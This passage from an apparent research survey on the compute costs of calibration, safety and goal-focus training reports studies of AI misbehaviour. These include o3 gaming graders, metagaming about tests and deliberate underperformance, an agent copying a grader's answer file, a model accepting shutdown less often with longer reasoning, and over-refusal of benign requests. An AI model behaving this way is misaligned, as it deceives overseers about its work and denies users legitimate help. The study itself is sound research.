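A stopping rule based on confidence works only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, and low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. A model that got 62% of HotpotQA questions right and stated 62% confidence in every answer could have almost no calibration error, but its confidence would be useless for deciding when to stop. AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence would score about 0.5. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model scored 0.50 and their RLCR model scored 0.69.

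A stopping rule can accept the first answer whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If the developer chooses that threshold by testing, giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones may matter more than calibration. Halving every confidence figure would ruin a model's calibration, but the rule would still accept the same answers if the threshold were halved too.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough test of this. The model answers a question several times and is prompted with "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)" after each response. Its probability of "Yes" is used as its confidence. The training target for each answer is its share of the total confidence. If three responses give 12 with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one gives 15 with a confidence of 0.6, the targets are 2.4/3.0 = 0.8 for the answer 12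 and 0.2 for the answer 15. This method needs no answer key, but it will also teach the model to be confident in any mistake it makes consistently.

Once trained, the model needs about ten extra tokens to state its confidence. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, weighting a trained Llama model's votes by confidence reached 85.0% accuracy with 94.2% fewer samples than ordinary voting. As with Yang and colleagues' result, the reduction in samples is relative to repeated sampling. Ordinary voting approaches that accuracy slowly, and was at 81.0% with 16 samples.

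Huang and colleagues also tried using the untrained model's confidence to choose among the trained model's responses. The table shows three cases of a rule that accepts the first response above a confidence threshold, with an average of 16 samples.

| Model and task | Calibration error before → after training | AUROC before → after | Accuracy with untrained → trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
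| Llama-3.1-8B, MathQA | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 83.4% → 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MathQA | 0.62 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.70 | 87.5% → 87.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, Object Counting | 0.47 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 64.8% → 70.8% |

Training greatly improved Qwen's calibration on MathQA, but its confidence ranked answers no better than before, and accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. The small distilled model's confidence had ranked answers no better than chance on the counting task, where training added six points of accuracy. In the other eight combinations of model and task, training added at most 0.6 points. But Llama's untrained confidence was also close to chance on the counting task, and training made no difference there. Still, much of the benefit was available without calibration training.

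### Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

If a model's confidence becomes reliable only after long reasoning, reliable confidence itself costs compute. The evidence on this appears to conflict.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon, Kim and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built from the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and had the models choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The paper's tables give two of the reasoning models identical results throughout, probably through a copying error, so the exact count may be off.)

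Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain why reasoning models are better calibrated. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% vs. 64%) but had a lower calibration error (0.21 vs. 0.25). Yoon and colleagues also cut the traces at different points and had the model state its confidence there. Calibration improved steadily over the course of the reasoning models' traces, but not over the non-reasoning models' traces. Removing the passages in which a model explored alternatives or backtracked made its calibration considerably worse, so some reasoning that looks like hesitation may help the model judge whether its answer is right.

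Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, after removing the experts' confidence labels. The model had to identify the experts' confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, with a thinking budget of zero to 24,576 tokens.

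| Thinking budget (tokens) | Labels matched |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 | 45.0% at best |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

The model overstated the experts' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, judging how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer, the overstatement rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Giving the model a search tool raised its match rate on the climate labels to 88.3%, so its main problem was a lack of information, which more reasoning could not supply.

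Yoon and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in its own answers matches how often they are right, while Lacombe and colleagues tested whether the model can guess how confident climate scientists and cancer researchers are in a statement. A model that labels every statement "very high" could look badly overconfident in the second test even if it correctly estimates that only a quarter of its labels match the experts'. Yoon and colleagues' evidence is therefore more relevant to stopping rules, and it suggests that confidence is least reliable early in a trace, when stopping would save the most compute.

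Their comparison between models still doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of training, and training can make calibration worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, correctness-only training made a distilled reasoning model more accurate at mathematics but raised its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.13. So more reasoning can improve calibration within a trace even though the training that teaches a model to reason makes its confidence less reliable.

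### Whether calibration itself saves compute

The most direct test is Wang and colleagues' own method, RLCM. During training, it cuts each trace at several points and has the model answer several times from each point to measure how often it is right. A small probe estimates the model's confidence at the same points. The reward favours traces in which the probe gives higher confidence at points that mostly lead to right answers than at points that mostly lead to wrong ones. The model doesn't have to write anything extra, because the probe estimates its confidence.

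Wang and colleagues trained RLCM and the correctness-only version from the same model on the same data, then tested both at a range of token budgets. RLCM was better calibrated at nearly every budget and about as accurate as the strongest alternative. Calibration training therefore barely changed the number of tokens needed to reach a given accuracy, so its alignment tax was roughly zero.

RLCM saved tokens only with an added rule for stopping inside the trace. With that rule, it used substantially fewer tokens on one mathematics benchmark than a model trained only for correctness, at similar target accuracies. Part of that saving came from RLCM's lower accuracy, because the correctness-only model overshot its targets.

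Calibration training saves compute only if the system acts on the confidence figure. A system that answers each question once and ignores the figure saves nothing, and with RLCR it uses extra tokens. A system that samples repeatedly can save a great deal if producing the figure takes few tokens. In Yang and colleagues' best case, the confidence rule needed 5.2 samples where agreement alone needed 12.9, a ratio of about 2.5. With C3RL, the model adds only a single number after each answer. If each sample instead became 2.7 times as long, as RLCR's did on HotpotQA, the confidence rule would use more tokens than counting which answers agree.

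## Safety training: reasoning about rules and refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests when answering them would help someone cause harm, and to answer the rest. It can save compute on harmful requests by replacing a long answer with a short refusal, much as abstaining does when a question lacks a premise. But most requests are benign, and any reasoning about whether to answer them uses extra compute.

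### Teaching a model to apply written rules

Earlier safety training used written rules only to decide which outputs to reward. The model saw the resulting labels and had to infer the rules from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and how to apply them in its trace. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, including o1. It works as follows:

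1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Collect prompts from different safety categories. Add the relevant rules to each prompt and have the model write a trace and an answer, so that the trace refers to the rules.
3. Filter the responses with a reward model that has access to the rules.
4. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts, traces and answers. The model must now recall the rules itself.
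5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

In the reasoning trace of one OpenAI example, the model works out what the user wants, recalls the policy on illegal behaviour, compares the two and concludes that it should refuse. The answer is a single sentence, so nearly all the tokens generated are in the trace.

A developer could instead put the rules in every prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, note that this makes the prompt long, which adds delay, and that the model may still miss the rule it needs. If the rules take up 2,000 tokens, reading them at GPT-6 Astra's listed prices costs as much as writing 400 tokens, before any discount for repeated input. A model trained on the rules is then cheaper to run if it recalls and applies them in fewer than 400 tokens on average, though all of those tokens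 are extra compared with a model that has no rules.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at both refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones. But o1 also differed from those models in general reasoning ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training or the compute it requires.

Pathmanathan and Huang used a similar method to train small chat models on the safety traces of larger or smaller reasoning models. The results depended heavily on the teacher. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the safety traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter one reduced its general performance by 48–57%.

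The trained models were also inconsistent. For many of the harmful requests that a model complied with on one attempt, more than half of its eight responses were safe. A rule for choosing among eight responses reduced harmful compliance by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by about 8% on grade-school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. Generating eight responses to every request instead of one is an alignment tax of 700% by Leike's definition, before counting the lost accuracy.

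### Shorter traces and earlier decisions

One way to reduce the overhead is to train on short safety traces. For its March 2025 experiments, *Safety Tax* introduced a dataset called DirectRefusal, in which every harmful question has the same brief trace followed by a refusal. The possible saving is easy to see in one of the paper's examples, where a model wrote more than 700 words of reasoning about which Spanish swear word begins with F. (Many people would consider that question harmless, which is the other difficulty with quick refusals.)

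Three other methods appear often in comparisons. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples with traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote using safety policies. SafeChain is a set of 40,000 examples from a distilled 70-billion-parameter R1 model. SafePath trains a model to start every trace with an eight-token reminder to think about safety first. The reminder takes almost no compute, but it can change the length of the text that follows.

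A model can also decide whether to refuse before it starts its trace. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this called PreSafe. They noticed that their models were much safer with reasoning switched off, so they trained a small classifier to predict which requests a safe model, such as the same model without reasoning, would refuse.

During PreSafe training, the classifier gives each request a refusal probability, p′. A linear layer reads the reasoning model's internal representation of the request and produces its own estimate, p. The training loss is

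L = L_task − λ [ p′ log p + (1 − p′) log(1 − p) ]

averaged over the requests. L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on examples that refuse harmful requests directly and reason normally about benign ones. The second part is smallest when p equals p′, so training changes the model's representation of a request to include whether it should refuse. Chen and colleagues discard the classifier and the linear layer after training. The model has to process the request anyway, so the early decision needs no extra tokens.

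PreSafe raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 34.0% to 94.6%, and the model's accuracy in mathematics and science stayed about the same. However, its refusal rate on benign requests also rose, from 4.0% to 11.4%. With Qwen3-8B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 73.6% to 95.5%, and refusals of benign ones fell slightly, from 11.8% to 10.8%. R2D, which trains the model to reason explicitly about safety, made Qwen3-8B refuse 71.8% of the benign requests.

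### Trace length on ordinary problems

Safety training can also change how a model reasons about questions unrelated to safety. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, using GPQA science questions and AIME 2024 mathematics problems. They compared the existing methods with two of their own, which both correct traces that recognize a request as harmful and then justify answering it. Safety Recomposition rewrites the faulty part of the trace. Safety Backtrack keeps the faulty part, adds a self-check at the end, and trains the model only on the self-check and the answer.

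The table gives accuracy and average tokens for two of the three models.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3%, 7,554 | 77.5%, 14,895 | 65.7%, 5,151 | 81.7%, 12,634 |
| STAR-1 | 57.3%, 3,449 | 71.3%, 12,338 | 54.6%, 3,564 | 72.9%, 11,863 |
| SafePath | 55.6%, 4,869 | 67.9%, 11,817 | 62.4%, 3,926 | 70.3%, 10,200 |
| SafeChain | 52.3%, 5,105 | 66.3%, 12,533 | 54.3%, 5,589 | 71.7%, 11,198 |
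| Safety Recomposition | 56.8%, 5,213 | 76.3%, 14,473 | 62.4%, 4,831 | 82.1%, 12,549 |
| Safety Backtrack | 54.3%, 6,540 | 77.5%, 14,882 | 61.6%, 6,452 | 77.1%, 12,319 |

(SafeChain's two accuracy figures for Qwen3-32B are identical to those of another method in the paper, SafeKey, so they may be a copying error.)

With STAR-1, Qwen3-8B used 54% fewer tokens on GPQA with no change in accuracy, which looks like a large negative alignment tax. On AIME, it used 17% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by more than six points. Qwen3-32B used 31% fewer tokens on GPQA, but accuracy fell by 11 points. Only the first comparison is at matched accuracy, so the token savings in the other two don't show that STAR-1 made the models more efficient.

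Even that comparison doesn't show that learning about safety made the model more efficient. The untrained Qwen3-8B might also have reached 57% on GPQA with a much smaller token budget, since the models Guan and colleagues tested often lost accuracy on GPQA late in their traces. The model also learns to imitate the 1,000 traces in STAR-1, and traces of the same length about an unrelated subject might have shortened its reasoning just as much.

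Some of the reasoning that STAR-1 removed was probably useful. Mao and colleagues used another language model to count the different kinds of reasoning steps in Qwen3-32B's AIME traces. Verification steps fell from 2.50 per problem to 2.10 with STAR-1 and stayed at 2.50 with Safety Backtrack.

With Safety Backtrack, by contrast, Qwen3-32B used 25% more tokens on GPQA and scored four points lower. The model may have learned to check itself on questions where checking didn't help, but the increase in tokens isn't consistent, since the same method shortened Qwen3-8B's GPQA traces by 13%. The four-point drop is only 16 of 396 answers and could largely be chance.

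Safety Recomposition comes closest to saving tokens without losing accuracy. It cut Qwen3-8B's GPQA tokens by 31%, with two fewer correct answers out of 396. On the harder AIME problems, it changed the two models' token counts by 3% or less and accuracy by about a point, so the alignment tax was roughly zero.

### The safety tax and attempts to remove it

The loss of accuracy used to be much larger. Safety Tax started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning a Qwen chat model. Reasoning training had raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also raised the share of harmful questions that got harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Five passes over 1,000 DirectRefusal examples cut that share to 0.8%, but lowered accuracy to 32.5%, below the original chat model's 40.8%.

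SafeChain data lowered accuracy less, to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions. Training on SafeChain's longer traces also took 1.47 times as long, about 15 minutes instead of 10 on eight chips. The extra time is trivial and is needed only once.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* suggests that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. Its remedy, DGR, has the model rewrite the safety traces and answers in its own words before training on them. DGR keeps the original if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it.

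Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training algorithm instead. Each update combines a gradient for safety, gₛ, with one for reasoning, gᵣ. If their inner product is negative, following the safety gradient would undo some of the reasoning gain. SAVeR² therefore removes the conflicting part:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − [ min(0, ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩) / ‖gᵣ‖² ] gᵣ

For example, if gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−0.5, 1), the inner product is −0.5 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 1). The update keeps the part that improves safety without affecting reasoning and drops the part that points opposite to gᵣ.

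The table gives average accuracy, but each study used different benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Remedy and starting model | Before safety training | Standard safety training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGR, s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 18.5% (DirectRefusal) | 48.7% |
| DGR, s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 40.7% (STAR-1) | 44.1% |
| SAVeR², R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5% | 61.5% (STAR-1) | 64.8% |
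| SAVeR², R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.4% | 68.7% (STAR-1) | 73.8% |
| Safety Recomposition, Qwen3-32B | 85.8% | 77.0% (STAR-1) | 84.9% |

DGR recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. Its tests also allowed only 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. That is half the score of a Qwen chat model of the same size, and s1.1-7B may often have run out of tokens. Under such a limit, a model that reasons longer after safety training looks the same as one that has lost ability.

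SAVeR²'s average scores are close to those of the original models, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and gains on other benchmarks made up for less than half of that loss. The projection itself had a modest effect. Without it, the same model scored 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench and 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500. The mathematical guarantee holds only for small updates, and it protects only the reasoning gradient computed on the training problems that SAVeR² selects because they conflict least with safety.

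SAVeR² also rewards the model for writing an explicit safety assessment, including on benign requests that resemble harmful ones. Training on these requests reduced wrongful refusals from 47.7% to 22.3%, though the original model's rate was only 4.7%. The assessments use extra tokens on some ordinary requests, and SAVeR²'s accuracy-based tax does not count those tokens.

### Whether the deliberation changes the decision

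Safety reasoning justifies the tokens it uses only if it improves decisions. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A linear probe of the model's activations at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. This alone doesn't show that the reasoning is useless, because many requests are clear enough to judge at once.

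They then cut traces at different points and had the model answer eight times from each point. If q is the share of refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how unsettled the decision is. It is 1 when the answers split evenly, 0.44 when seven of eight agree, and 0 when they all agree. After 20% of the trace, this measure averaged below 0.2 in every model. The remaining 80% rarely changed the outcome, so early exit could probably skip much of the reasoning on requests the model will refuse.

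In 15–34% of the traces, the model switched at least once between favouring refusal and favouring an answer. Most of these switches (71–92%) had no statistically significant effect on the final decision, although they look like deliberation.

Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. Each model's usual decision to answer or refuse stayed the same for 70–97% of requests. With reasoning on, three models answered more of both the harmful and the benign requests, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model got better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Mao and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 41.5% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 30.9% with it off. In most of the failures they studied, the model had already identified the harm in its reasoning trace.

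Safety training often shifted the balance between answering and refusing in the same way. In Ri and colleagues' tests on unusually difficult requests, STAR-1 cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised its refusals of benign ones from 6.0% to 45.5%. The shift went the other way for GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose from 26.5% to 71.7%.

These results conflict with OpenAI's account of o1, which improved on both kinds of request. Ri and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because it keeps the model the same. But their models are smaller than o1 probably is, and a model trained to recall detailed policies may use its trace better. Their data are consistent with this possibility, since when a change of direction in the trace did have a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 87–98% of the time.

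### Measured overhead

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *ReasAlign* that safety reasoning can help. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't normally write a reasoning trace, to resist instructions that outsiders plant in material such as emails. The model analyses the user's request, identifies any conflicting instructions and then carries out the original task. On the SEP benchmark, planted instructions succeeded 1.1% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a copy trained on the same data without the reasoning. The two models did about equally well when there was no attack.

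The reasoning may have helped mainly during training, by showing the model why each answer was right. Testing the trained model without its reasoning would show how much of the benefit depends on generating reasoning tokens at run time. The task also differs from judging a single request, because the model has to compare two sets of instructions.

Li and colleagues compared ReasAlign's token use with that of Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore outside instructions without reasoning about them. They counted only tasks that each model completed. ReasAlign used slightly more tokens on SEP and many more on CyberSecEval2, where it completed 94.6% of tasks and Meta SecAlign completed 56.4%. It used fewer tokens on AlpacaEval2 because Meta SecAlign wrote excessively long answers, so that result isn't evidence that safety reasoning saves compute.

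Those counts are for a single line of reasoning. By default, ReasAlign generates three candidates for each step and has a judge model choose one, which roughly triples the tokens. On SEP, this lowered the attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.1%. A single line of reasoning therefore provided most of the protection, and Li and colleagues recommend using a small number of candidates.

In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to be safe within a token budget. They started from L1, which follows a length target given in the prompt, and trained it on SafeChain requests with random targets of up to 4,000 tokens. The reward combined a safety score with a length penalty. The trained models gave safer responses as the target rose from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

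This seems to contradict Ri and colleagues, who found that forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point didn't change its decisions. The results may differ because a low target stops a trace before its natural end. Balaji and colleagues also used only 60 test requests and models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. A fixed target is a wasteful way to improve safety, because the model uses up to 3,600 tokens on a refusal that could take one sentence.

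They also stored the parameters with less precision, which reduces the compute needed per token but can make a model less safe. With 8 bits per parameter, the safety score fell by 3–7%. With 4 bits and a 512-token target, it fell from 40% to 10%.

### The net cost for a mix of requests

None of these experiments measures total compute on a realistic mix of harmful and benign requests, but a rough estimate is possible. The following assumptions are illustrative, not measured:

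- 1% of requests are harmful.
- Without safety training, a response averages 2,000 tokens for a benign request and 1,500 for a harmful one, including the trace.
- A model that checks safety in its trace uses 400 tokens to refuse and adds 50 tokens to each benign response.
- A model that decides before reasoning uses 30 tokens to refuse and adds none to benign responses.
- Both safety-trained models refuse every harmful request and answer every benign one as well as before.

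| Tokens per 1,000 requests | 10 harmful | 990 benign | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 15,000 | 1,980,000 | 1,995,000 | – |
| Safety check in the trace | 4,000 | 2,029,500 | 2,033,500 | +1.9% |
| Decision before reasoning | 300 | 1,980,000 | 1,980,300 | −0.7% |

The check saves 1,100 tokens on each harmful request, but there are 99 benign requests for every harmful one. It would save compute overall only if it used less than about 11 tokens per benign request, or if more than 4% of requests were harmful. Deciding early saves compute whatever the share of harmful requests, but the saving is tiny because so few requests are harmful.

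Both figures are small compared with the side effects of safety training on ordinary reasoning. A 10% change in the length of benign responses would change the total by 198,000 tokens, about five times the net number of tokens the check adds. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the change in GPQA trace length ranged from −54% to +25%. The style and length of the training examples may therefore affect compute more than whether the model stops to consider safety.

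Wrongful refusals can also distort the estimate. If the model with the safety check refused 5% of benign requests, using 400 tokens each time, its total would fall by about 82,000 tokens. That would turn a 1.9% increase in token use into an apparent saving of 2.2%, but about 50 in every 1,000 people would get no answer to a reasonable question.

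## Training for goal focus: staying on the task

A model that has accepted a task can still use tokens to pursue irrelevant details in the prompt, reason about how a grader will score its answer, or do work the user never requested. Goal focus means using that reasoning for the user's task instead. The hypothesis is that a model trained out of these habits needs fewer tokens than a copy without that training to reach the same accuracy on the same tasks.

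Nobody appears to have published a direct test that compares token counts at matched accuracy before and after training against reward hacking or off-task actions. Researchers have instead measured distraction, wasted work by agents and models' reasoning about graders.

### Distraction in long traces

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning can lower accuracy. The study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The main tasks were answering counting questions that included irrelevant mathematics or code, predicting students' grades from facts about their lives, and solving logic-grid puzzles.

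Gema and colleagues' summary describes a question that asks how many fruits the user has. The user has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer about questions with irrelevant mathematics, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. The reasoning traces often reached the simple answer and then went back to the probabilities.

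Gema and colleagues varied response length by requesting different reasoning budgets. They also sampled five responses to each question without mentioning a budget and sorted them by length. Among these samples, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. That drop didn't appear when the prompt set a budget, so some responses may have been long because the model had already gone wrong. On the logic puzzles, accuracy also fell with length more consistently when the models chose the length themselves.

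In the grade prediction task, longer reasoning made Opus 4 rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this without any training.

Extra distractors also made the traces longer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) likewise finds that distractors increase token use and lower accuracy. A model that learned to ignore distractors could therefore use fewer tokens and answer more accurately, at least on prompts that contain them. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on standard arithmetic problems stayed high however long the models reasoned.

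The models also answered multiple-choice questions about safety-relevant attitudes. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most results on the other safety questions were flat or noisy. These are stated attitudes to imagined situations, so they are weak evidence about what the models would do.

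### Agents that do more than the task needs

An agent can stray from its task through its actions as well as its reasoning. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), an early study, used "overthinking" to mean relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each agent's run from 0 to 10, without showing it whether the fix had worked. The scores were based on three patterns: planning at length without acting, issuing several dependent actions without waiting for results, and ending the task based on a predicted result instead of a test. On a sample of 20 runs, the model's scores correlated strongly with those of four experts.

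Across 4,018 runs on software problems from SWE-bench Verified, higher scores were associated with fewer solved problems. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models. Difficult problems could have caused both the high scores and the failures. An agent that gives up early also gets a high score, even though it uses few tokens.

Cuadron and colleagues then used the score to choose among several attempts by o1:

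| o1 setting | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, one attempt | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, lowest score of two attempts | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, lowest score of three attempts | 30.3% | about $1,200 |
| High effort, one attempt | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The reported 43% saving compares two low-effort attempts with one high-effort attempt that solved slightly more problems. Three low-effort attempts come closer to matching the high-effort attempt's accuracy, but they save only about 14%. The reported costs also seem to exclude the judge, since two attempts at $400 each account for the full $800. Nobody retrained the model, so the saving comes from selecting among attempts.

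*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) gives a much more detailed measurement. A judge model marked removable text in runs by six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. This text included restated information, repeated lookups, padding and detours (explorations that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary). The judge marked about 18% of output tokens as waste, and detours made up most of it for almost every model.

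To check the judge's markings, Zeng and colleagues deleted restatements and padding from the reasoning of one model, Kimi-K3, while it worked. The model then chose its next action based on the reasoning that remained.

| Reasoning deleted | Solved, SWE-bench Verified | Solved, MCP-Atlas (general tool use) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restatements and padding (41% and 46% of reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
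| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Much of the reasoning was evidently unnecessary for choosing the next action. But deleting it saved no output tokens, because the model had already written the text and then had to generate its action again. Saving tokens would require a model that doesn't write those passages in the first place.

Better goal focus might not remove the detours, because even an agent fully committed to the task would try some approaches that fail, particularly with unfamiliar tools. Zeng and colleagues found that waste varied more between benchmarks than between models, and they traced some of the waste to the software around the model. Three of the agent systems they tested started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and repeated retries.

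Continuing to work after the task is complete is a clearer lapse. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes coding agents that kept revising solutions after seeing all the tests pass, and others that spent turns on unrelated work. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes kept going after it had a working solution and introduced bugs. Stopping earlier in such cases would have saved tokens and given a better result.

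Agents also gather more information than they need. *Sophrosyne* (2026) finds that database agents looked up table structures up to 65% more often than their queries required, and that raising reasoning effort hardly changed this. *JET* (2026) forces agents to answer questions about code after every step. On many questions, the answers stopped improving while the agent kept making tool calls. JET then aims to train agents to explore just enough. Any saving would come from that efficiency objective, not from alignment training.

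### Reasoning about graders and tests

Some models reason about who will score their work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this in versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

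| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. In separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. These figures don't measure how many tokens that reasoning used, because a transcript counts the same whether it contains one sentence about the grader or fifty.

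Reward-seeking can add work, though. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model added an unrelated string-parsing pattern to its code because a hidden grading script checked for it.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) provides the closest evidence on reasoning length. Metagaming means reasoning about scoring or oversight from outside the scenario the model has been given. During o3's capability training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant. It therefore seems to have replaced other reasoning instead of adding to it, so removing it might not shorten the traces.

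Alignment training didn't reliably remove it either. OpenAI compared the late version from capability training with the o3 it released:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Even the large drop in the last row is ambiguous, because the model may still have such thoughts without writing them down. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that some of the alignment training his group did with OpenAI at least doubled the model's awareness of being tested. Such training could make the model use more tokens reasoning about the grader.

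Models do little of this reasoning in ordinary use, so removing it would save few tokens. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT turns and 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. Even if those ChatGPT turns were ten times as long as average and consisted of nothing else, eliminating them would save only about 0.3% of tokens. The true rate may be higher, since monitors miss cases and models can respond to a grader without mentioning it. Rates on tests are higher but vary by model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of traces under every condition.

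A faulty reward can also make a model switch back and forth between two answers as it reasons. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it during Opus 4.6's training, on problems where the answer key was wrong. In one example, the model repeatedly worked out that a triangle's area was 24, kept writing 48, and finally answered 48, which the faulty key had rewarded. Correcting the key should remove the error and the wasted tokens. But Anthropic saw no such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use, so the reduction in tokens would come almost entirely from training.

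### When the shortcut is cheaper

Reward hacking often takes less work than solving the problem, so training against it could increase compute. In an example from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent must extract certain identifiers from a server log. The honest method takes about eight tool calls. An o3 agent instead used two calls to find a file containing the grader's answers and copy them. When Thaman removed access to the file, the same agent did the work honestly.

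Across the benchmark, closing such loopholes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The table combines those rates with the tool-call counts from the log example. It assumes that every exploit saves as many calls as the one in the example and every honest run succeeds.

| Per 1,000 runs | Exploits | Tool calls | Calls per honest result |
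|---|---|---|---|
| Loopholes open | 65 | 7,610 | 8.14 |
| Loopholes closed | 8 | 7,952 | 8.02 |

Total tool calls rise by 4.5%, but calls per honest result fall slightly, because calls no longer go to runs that only appear to do the work. Whether removing reward hacking increases compute use therefore depends on how researchers count a hacked result. A matched-accuracy comparison should count only problems the model actually solved.

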